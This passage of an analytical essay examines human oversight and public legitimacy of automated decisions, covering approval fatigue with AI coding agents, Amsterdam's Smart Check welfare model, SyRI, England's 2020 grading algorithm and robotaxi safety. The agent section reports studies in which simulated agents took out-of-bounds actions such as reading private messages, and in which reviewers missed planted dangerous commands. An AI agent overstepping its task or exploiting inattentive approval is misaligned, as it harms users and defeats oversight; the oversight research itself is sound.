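Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but missing an error may be worse than overturning a correct decision. Even if the reviewer checks all 10,000 cases at her original rates, the review is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 1.6 times as bad as overturning a correct decision (475 / 300). This is plausible if most of the system's errors leave honest tenants without money and most of the reviewer's errors let a doubtful claim through.

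### Approving an agent's requests

Programmers who use AI agents often act as reviewers, because the agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

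Most requests are presumably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

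The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have interrupted the programmer for every request. But Anthropic ran this study to decide whether to make the automated check its default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones.

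People seem to judge some requests much more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, perhaps because a plan describes what will happen more often than a command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approving the request authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't included enough information for them to decide.

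*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) accept that developers can't inspect everything an agent produces, and propose that they check selected evidence instead, such as the agent's key decisions, assumptions and uncertainty. This would reduce the workload, but if the agent supplies the evidence itself, developers depend on its honesty.

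In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the out-of-bounds actions and blocked 5.9% of the actions that the task required. These rates are very close to those of the reviewer with 10,000 decisions, but here review roughly halved the number of mistakes per person, from 7 to 3.5, because more than a third of the agent's actions were out of bounds. If only 5% had been out of bounds, review with the same rates would have raised the number of mistakes per 10,000 actions from 500 to about 760.

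Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for what the agent could always do, never do, or do only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests, so about 60% of the out-of-bounds actions went ahead. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have been happy with the extra actions, especially a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so an organisation shouldn't take its reviewers' sense of control as evidence that they are in control.

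### Answering for the result

Defenders of human judgement can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. A tenant who loses her benefit may want someone to listen to her and take responsibility for the decision, even if that person is wrong as often as the software. Green criticises oversight policies but accepts the argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

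*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, tracing, requires that behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. In the paper's example, an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, denied someone food. The system failed the first condition because it did not respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and the second because no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the denial.

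If a reviewer is useful only because she corrects errors, a defender of the reduction claim can treat her as one more component and count the errors that remain. But even if the software made no errors, a tenant could still ask who had decided to stop her payment and why. Hearing the tenant can also improve accuracy, because she may bring facts that neither the software nor the caseworker had. The right to a human review after an automated decision, which many of the policies in Green's survey include, serves both purposes, but it helps only people who know about it and can afford to wait.

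A nominal reviewer may have no real influence and serve only to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings they used instead were misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters, one of which clogged before the accident.

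In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by the chief's estimate, the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the officers hadn't chosen to buy it. They could have investigated more carefully, but as Green argues, the chief and the companies were more responsible for the arrest.

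This is an argument against pretending that someone is in control. It doesn't show that nobody should answer for AI decisions. A caseworker can fairly be held responsible for a stopped payment if she could see why the software had flagged it, had time to check, and could clear the tenant without getting into trouble. If she had five minutes and an unexplained score, whoever arranged her work that way should answer for it. Green would therefore require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works and to submit that evidence to the public for approval.

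## Public legitimacy

Under Green's proposal, the public could reject an algorithm before an agency starts using it. A caseworker who reviews the algorithm's flags can clear a tenant, but she can't decide whether the city should screen tenants at all, and she may not know who made that decision.

### The right to decide and the belief in it

Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to decide. In the sociological sense, it is people's belief that those who decided had that right. A survey can measure this belief, but it can't show that the right exists. If officials in the hypothetical city forged the minutes of a council vote and every resident believed the minutes, the screening software would be legitimate only in the sociological sense.

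Neither sense is the same as popularity. A newly elected council that raises parking fees may be very unpopular, but it still had the right to raise them. Legality is closer, since people who break the law have usually exceeded their authority. But an official might have the legal power to buy the software from a general budget without telling anyone, and residents could reasonably object that their representatives should have made that decision. Trust is also different, because a tenant may trust the software to leave honest claims alone and still deny that the city had any right to go through her records.

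Philosophers have mostly studied the legitimacy of states. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines the legitimacy of private companies whose automated systems affect people's finances, careers and access to health care. A company has no voters, so its right to decide must come from another source, perhaps its customers' consent or the law.

Political scientists divide legitimacy into input, process (often called throughput) and output. Input is about who had a say, such as whether elected councillors voted on the screening software and whether tenants could make their case first. Process is about how the city decides, including whether outsiders can inspect the rules and whether a tenant can contest a flag. Output is about what the decision achieves, such as less fraud without making honest tenants' rent late. A decision can do well on one and badly on another, as when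 a council votes unanimously for software that turns out to be useless, or officials secretly introduce software that works very well. Output overlaps with what engineers already measure, so a defender of the reduction claim can accept it easily, but input and process are harder to fit into the claim.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to get all three right. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a program that scored applications for social assistance. Officials began designing it in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents had faced false accusations, and the government resigned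 over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers picked out suspicious applications, and investigators could then demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to select the applications instead, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find more of the faulty applications. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

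The developers used a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual characteristics. It considered 15 characteristics, including assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. In *Researchworthiness*, the program's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city explained that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

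The training data were a weak point. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices too. Lighthouse Reports, which designed tests that the city ran on its own data, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

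### One model, several verdicts on bias

The city first tried the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse calculated four measures of how it treated people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
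| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last, which shows that the model's flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

The measures disagree because the share of applicants with nothing to investigate differs between the groups in the data. Dividing 13.70 by 25.86 gives about 53% for the Dutch applicants, and the same calculation gives about 40% for the others. Lighthouse explains that when such rates differ, narrowing the gap on one measure inevitably widens it on another. The rates depend on investigators' judgements, so part of the difference may be due to prejudice.

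As with COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, someone had to choose a standard of fairness. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

By the city's chosen measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The developers therefore reweighted the training data. Among the applications labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and they did the opposite among the remaining applications. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and suspicion, and the gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. But the gap widened for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

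The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to the city's project history on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one. It also notes that the model had replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison and its favourable verdict needs some caution. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder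 to explain.

### What the benefit recipients objected to

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory, and thought processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

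The developers removed age and some other variables, and the city went ahead. It informed the elected city council only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. City councillors held a technical session on the evaluation the following March and endorsed his decision in April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

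The pilot therefore ended for a technical reason. If the tests had gone well, the city would probably have continued, and the objections about personal data and democratic control would have been just as strong. A better model could have partly addressed the complaint about bias, but not the other objections.

The old procedure, which remained after the pilot ended, was also unfair. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

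### SyRI: authority without verification

SyRI, the fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, had stronger democratic backing than Smart Check. An act had provided its legal basis since 2014, and an accompanying decree listed the 17 categories of data it could use. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that the law had a legitimate purpose and that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. It rejected the claimants' argument that the government first had to prove that SyRI worked.

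The court objected mainly to the process. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might otherwise adjust their behaviour. Nobody had to tell citizens that the system had processed their data or reported them as a risk. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole beforehand, and the committee that advised on projects consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants but could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with it.

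The court could not determine whether SyRI was accurate, because the government had given it nothing to check. Even a flawless model would have had the same problem, because no citizen or judge could have known it was flawless.

The dispute over such systems continues in the Netherlands. In May, NL Times (2026) reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

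### England's exam grades

After the government cancelled school exams in March 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without them. Its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Their estimates were optimistic and would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exam taken at about 18, from 7.7% to 13.9%. An algorithm therefore predicted how many of each grade a school should get, using the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment.

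If a school's physics students had never got an A*, the algorithm might allow the school none, however brilliant its top-ranked student, unless the new students had much better earlier results. In classes too small for reliable statistics, teachers' optimistic estimates counted for more, so a similar student there could do better.

Nearly 40% of A-level results were lower than teachers' estimates, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*. Students protested, and within days the government let them use their teachers' grades if those were higher.

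Some of the failure was technical. In tests on 2019 data, the method was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review* attributes the withdrawal of the algorithms to "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

A better prediction would not have satisfied everyone, however. Students had expected their own work to determine their grades, but the algorithm used the results of past students at their school. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation found in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that all four nations had failed to win public confidence, although their models differed. The exam regulators had consulted the public, but mainly about the calculation rather than its effect on individual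 students. They published the full method only on results day, and few people had checked individual results by then.

BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the fundamental mistake was to believe the system "would ever be acceptable to the public". His claim is about public acceptance and doesn't settle whether the government had the right to grade students this way. Elected ministers had, after all, ordered the regulator to find some method.

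### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, used factorial vignettes, short descriptions of a decision whose details vary between respondents, to separate factors that change together in real cases. They varied how important a company's decision was, what data it used, how it turned out, and which safeguards applied. Respondents considered decisions with good outcomes more legitimate. Notices and impact statements, two common safeguards, generally made no difference, but the chance to appeal could raise the perceived legitimacy of a decision with a bad outcome.

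In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Martin and Waldman applied the method to public policy. The same mistakes reduced perceived legitimacy more when people made them than when algorithms did. The source of the data had no effect, which is surprising given how much personal data mattered to Amsterdam's Participation Council. Perhaps it matters more to people who have to hand over their own bank statements than to people who only read about someone else doing so.

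Benefit recipients seem to react differently. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises the surveys by Dong and colleagues, which had over 3,200 participants. Some of the British participants learned that they could appeal the AI program's decisions to a human official, but this increased their trust only slightly and hardly changed how they felt about using AI for benefits. People who disliked this use of AI also had less trust in governments that adopted it, though the surveys can't show which attitude caused the other.

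Human involvement may help more when it comes before the decision. In *Legit or Not?*, Sanchez Velez (2025) showed 164 participants descriptions of Dutch local government that varied in how complex the task was and whether a human oversaw the algorithm. Participants saw algorithmic decisions as less legitimate when the task was complex or nobody oversaw the algorithm. The result is tentative because the study was a master's thesis with a small sample.

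Whether people see a decision as legitimate may depend more on the outcome than on who decides. In an experiment on content moderation, American Facebook users saw decisions with randomly varied descriptions of who had made them. They considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of ordinary users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. If this also holds for benefits decisions, a city could make its software seem more legitimate by approving more claims, without giving anyone a greater say.

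### Consultation that changes nothing

Amsterdam asked benefit recipients for advice and then did what they had advised against. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole Participation Council would never have supported the idea. If he was right, the city could hardly make the project depend on the council's consent. The council's role was also only advisory, and making its advice binding would have given it a veto.

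The consultation had some effect, because it led to variables being removed from the model. But the city had asked whether to go ahead, and it used the answer to decide how. That difference mattered greatly to the recipients. The city could have defended its decision better if the elected councillors, who did have the authority to overrule the recipients, had heard both sides and voted before the pilot. Their absence from the decision was arguably a more serious flaw than the rejection of the advice.

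Consultation can confer some legitimacy even when it doesn't change the plan. Tenants may study the plan and approve it, or they may object and the city may still have good reasons to go ahead, which it can publish. But the tenants' response must have been able to change the decision, and a city can't honestly claim that it was if it signed the contract before inviting comments.

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and later added a principle about respect for disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than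 1,000 people from around the world with its published rules for model behaviour, and changed the rules to address some of the differences.

Both exercises had some effect, unlike many consultations, but each company chose the questions and kept the final decision. A sample of 1,000 people can show a company what a larger public would probably say, but nobody elected those people to consent on others' behalf. They also advised only on how a model should behave, not on whether the company should build or release it.

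### Objections to giving the public a say

One objection is that the public can be badly informed. In 2020 many people believed that the grading algorithm had put poorer students at a disadvantage. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that the regulators' analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups, and it considers the mistaken belief a key cause of the anger. But the regulators hadn't yet published the method, so people could hardly have studied it, and an individual student could have a fair complaint even if the averages were fine. A partial remedy, based on Amsterdam's technical session, is to explain a system to elected representatives and let them question its developers before they decide. Amsterdam held its session after the pilot, but it would have been more useful beforehand.

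Majorities can also approve of wrongs. Voters who never claim a housing benefit may accept checks that they would resent undergoing themselves. Courts can protect the minority from laws the legislature has passed, as the Hague court did in the SyRI ruling. Defenders of democracy usually accept such limits because they think no majority has the right to decide everything. But these limits give judges considerable power, and the Hague court itself acknowledged that it had to show restraint in reviewing the legislature's choices.

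Public participation can be staged. Officials can invite only friendly groups, ask only about details, or ignore whatever they don't like. Outsiders can detect some of this if officials announce beforehand what is still undecided, let someone else choose the participants, and reply to each objection in writing. But officials determined to get their way could do all of that without seriously considering the objections.

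It also matters whether the people consulted can keep objecting. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the pilot ended. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The rules that the Municipality of Amsterdam (2025) adopted for a new advisory council bar former members of the old one from joining. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but a council is a weak check on the city if the city can dissolve it.

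## Whether robustness can be traded for legitimacy

Officials who have dissolved an advisory council, or never asked one, may argue that the lack of consultation doesn't matter because their software works so well. Officials whose residents voted for a system may feel less need to test it. Both groups treat robustness and legitimacy as things that can be traded for each other, but "trade" has four meanings here, and each kind of trade can go in either direction.

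| Kind of trade | Robustness at the expense of legitimacy | Legitimacy at the expense of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The city keeps its fraud rules secret so that applicants can't adapt to them | The city publishes its rules, and some applicants learn to evade them |
| Evaluation | A high score for robustness offsets a low one for legitimacy | A popular system passes although small changes upset it |
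| Earning | Years of good results win people's approval | People who approve of a system report its faults and pay for repairs |
| Substitution | A certificate takes the place of public consent | Public consent takes the place of testing |

Designers often trade one goal for another, and the Dutch government used the argument in the table to defend SyRI's secrecy. Sometimes a designer can avoid the conflict between robustness and legitimacy. If the hypothetical city gave tenants a written reason for every flag, tenants could contest the flags more easily, and engineers would learn from their complaints which tax records were out of date.

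Neither robustness nor legitimacy can substitute for the other. A certified radius doesn't determine who may use the software, and a referendum wouldn't make a flag less sensitive to a typing error. It is more plausible that robustness could help earn legitimacy, since good results do change people's minds. Residents' approval, however, makes a fragile system more robust only if engineers act on the faults residents report.

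### Two systems and the choice of a rule

Trades in evaluation are harder to judge because the evaluator accepts that robustness and legitimacy both matter. Suppose the city scores two systems from 0 to 1. System A gets 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for legitimacy, and system B gets 0.6 for both.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Weighted mean, 70% on robustness | 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 | 0.60 | A |
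| Geometric mean | √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
| Floor of 0.5 on each | Excluded | Passes | B |

The measurements are the same in every row, so the choice of rule determines whether robustness can make up for lost legitimacy. The arithmetic mean is a compensatory rule, under which each point of robustness makes up for a lost point of legitimacy. The geometric mean allows some compensation, but not enough for A, which would score only √0.3, or about 0.55, even with perfect robustness. Under the minimum and the floor, extra robustness doesn't help A.

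Under the unweighted rules, the reverse case, a popular but fragile system with 0.3 for robustness and 0.9 for legitimacy, would get exactly the same results as A. A city that wants to reject this system and accept A therefore needs a reason from outside the arithmetic to give robustness more weight.

### How engineers combine criteria

Engineers often use a weighted mean. *ComplAI* (2022) weights a model's scores for explainability, robustness, fairness, performance and resistance to changes in the data, and adds them up to get an "AI Trust factor". The organisation's own experts usually set the weights. In the city's case, any weight above 50% on robustness makes A the winner, so a department that already prefers A can get that result by choosing an expert who would weight robustness that heavily.

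*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) reduces dependence on one set of weights by sampling many preferences that users might have. In tests on two collections of language-model assessments, the method did better than both averaging and Pareto optimality, which rules out a system only if another is at least as good on everything and better on something. Pareto optimality can't separate A from B, because each wins on one criterion. Sampling may not separate them either, since A would win exactly half the time if every weight from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The result also depends on whose preferences are sampled, and tenants who never chose the software may not count as its users.

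France's Confiance.ai programme, which develops methods for trustworthy industrial AI, also treats trustworthiness as a problem with many criteria. One tool for such problems is the Choquet integral, which allows criteria to interact. *BACQ* (2024) explains it for benchmarks of quantum computers. With two criteria, a simple version is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃ · min(a₁, a₂) + w₄ · max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the scores and the four weights add up to 1. A weight on the minimum means that the criteria are complementary, so the worse score drags down the better one. A weight on the maximum means that they are redundant, so the better score partly rescues the worse one. Let w₁ and w₂ be 0.25 each. If the remaining 0.5 goes to the minimum, A scores 0.45 and loses to B's 0.60. If it goes to the maximum, A scores 0.75 and wins.

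This at least forces the evaluator to state whether one quality can stand in for the other, but it requires many judgements. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) warns that the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For the seven characteristics in NIST's framework, an evaluator would have to choose 126 values, or about 28 if only pairs of criteria interact. NIST gives no formula for combining the characteristics.

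Compensation can also slip in when an evaluator combines evidence. *CRiDiT* (2026), a method for scoring trust while a system is running, addresses a problem with Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining evidence, in which positive evidence can swamp strong negative evidence. Suppose we treat A's scores as evidence, so that one source supports the system with a strength of 0.9 and opposes it with 0.1, while the other supports it with 0.3 and opposes it with 0.7. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the sources and rescales the rest:

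support = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

B would get only 0.69. *CRiDiT* instead divides the conflict between the two conclusions in proportion to the evidence for each, which gives both systems about 0.65. The negative evidence counts for more, but it doesn't rule A out.

The European guidelines forbid balancing absolute rights. If a system would require such a trade, it "should not proceed in that form", as Laux and colleagues point out. But the right to privacy isn't absolute, and the guidelines don't list a city council vote among the absolute rights.

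### Whether legitimacy can have a score

Even the floor depends on A's 0.3 being a meaningful measure of legitimacy. It might be the share of residents who think the city had the right to buy the software, but that measures perceived legitimacy. It might be the share of steps the city completed on a ten-item checklist, but then skipping the council vote would lower the score no more than failing to print a leaflet.

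The result also depends on how the legitimacy scores are spaced. Suppose a second evaluator agrees with every ranking but replaces each legitimacy score with its square root. The 0.3 becomes 0.55 and the 0.6 becomes 0.77, so A wins with an arithmetic mean of 0.72 to B's 0.69. Neither evaluator is wrong, because there is no way to measure whether the step from a secret purchase to a public one is as large as the step from a public purchase to a council vote.

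Legitimacy seems to come in degrees. A council vote after a hearing gives the city a better claim than a vote without one, and both are better than forged minutes. This only ranks the cases, but a ranking is enough to set a floor, since the city can require at least a council vote without deciding how many points a vote is worth. An average would need those points, which is a good reason to prefer floors here.

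### What people say they would give up

Researchers have tried to measure the trade-off between robustness and legitimacy by asking people about it. Much of this work concerns explanations, which are only one part of a legitimate process but an important one, because a tenant can hardly contest a flag that nobody can explain.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People wanted explanations when having them required no trade-off. In one study, 261 Americans rated the importance of an AI system being explainable on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was at least 3.72 whether the system was right 60% or 90% of the time. In other studies, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was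 distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

Participants in two further studies moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. Zero meant indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. The preference for accuracy was stronger when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had most wanted explanations.

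These averages are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, and in the larger study the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small. Nussberger and colleagues also warn that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

People who have longer to think may answer differently. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. They voted on three AI systems in four scenarios. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in the other two. The results are tentative because there were only 36 jurors, but they suggest that the same trade-off would not suit both a diagnosis and a benefit claim.

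For public services, the surveys of benefits by Dong and colleagues measured a trade-off rate between accuracy and speed. Both concern performance, so the rate doesn't show how much accuracy anyone would give up for a say in the decision.

The best-known rate for self-driving cars comes from a survey of 499 people in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in Tianjin, China, and saw different levels of fatal risk for either a human driver or a self-driving car. They rated each level "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Liu and colleagues related the share who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.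 In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu said the result came from a single survey and was "not conclusive".

### Preference and permission

Suppose a survey found that the city's residents would, on average, give up the council vote if the software made 4% fewer mistakes. The city still couldn't skip the vote once its engineers had achieved that reduction, because the residents only said what they would accept and haven't agreed to the trade. Similarly, if you tell a pollster you would sell your house for €400,000, a stranger who leaves that sum on your doorstep and moves in is still trespassing.

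Averages make this worse, because they combine people who would accept the trade with people who wouldn't. In the benefit surveys, claimants liked the AI program less than non-claimants did, so an average taken mostly from non-claimants would mainly reflect the views of people to whom the issue matters less. A tenant who would happily give up her own right to an explanation still can't give up her neighbour's right to one.

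The same reasoning applies to refusals. YouGov found that 78% of 1,002 American adults would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. This doesn't make driverless taxis illegitimate, since a regulator may license a service that most people would rather not use. Surveys can still help whoever has the authority to decide, for example by showing a council that tenants care more about appeals than it had assumed.

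### Cruise and the missing information

Robotaxis are a useful real-world case because they have crash statistics, regulators and a public with strong opinions. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless service in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators found that Cruise had withheld information about the crash. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, the company lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

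A good safety record couldn't have compensated for this, because regulators depend on companies for much of the evidence about safety. Outsiders also couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police, but it had no mileage to divide them by, because companies don't have to publish their mileage and only Waymo did.

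The withheld information damaged legitimacy as well as the evidence. California had allowed Cruise onto the roads through a lawful procedure, but regulators can't properly decide whether to renew permission if the company hides relevant facts. Likewise, if residents approve a fragile system because someone told them it was robust, they haven't agreed to the risk they are running.

### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

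Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a far better case for trading robustness for legitimacy. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars had about 3 of these most serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. The independent IIHS study, which used data from 2021 to 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, though only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

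An 82% reduction makes Waymo's cars five to six times as safe by that measure, which is above the Tianjin threshold. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues asked about deaths and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far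 less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) adds that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. According to the company, the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

The department didn't let millions of safe miles on city streets offset the danger to construction workers. It set a minimum safety standard for freeways, banned Waymo from them until the company demonstrates that it has fixed the problem, and left the street service running. An average over all roads would probably still have favoured Waymo. The cars weren't robust enough to cope well with a change in their surroundings, and a legitimate permit from the state didn't prevent this failure.

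### Whether good driving earns approval

Waymo's statistics haven't made driverless cars popular. In YouGov's May survey, *Driverless Cars* (2026), 32% of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about their development, and 61% were not very or not at all enthusiastic. Few people have any experience of them, as Pew Research Center reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of people in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used driverless ride-hailing.

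Experience may make people more comfortable with self-driving cars. In a survey of 8,567 people, the TBD National Center found that those who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one, or walking or cycling near one. Part of this is surely self-selection, because nervous people are less likely to book a ride. Approval of a company and willingness to use its service can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew.

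Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the technology's limits, including the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. Performance isn't the only thing that wins people over. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, describes a Texas poll that found support for the idea of self-driving vehicles, along with a desire for stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

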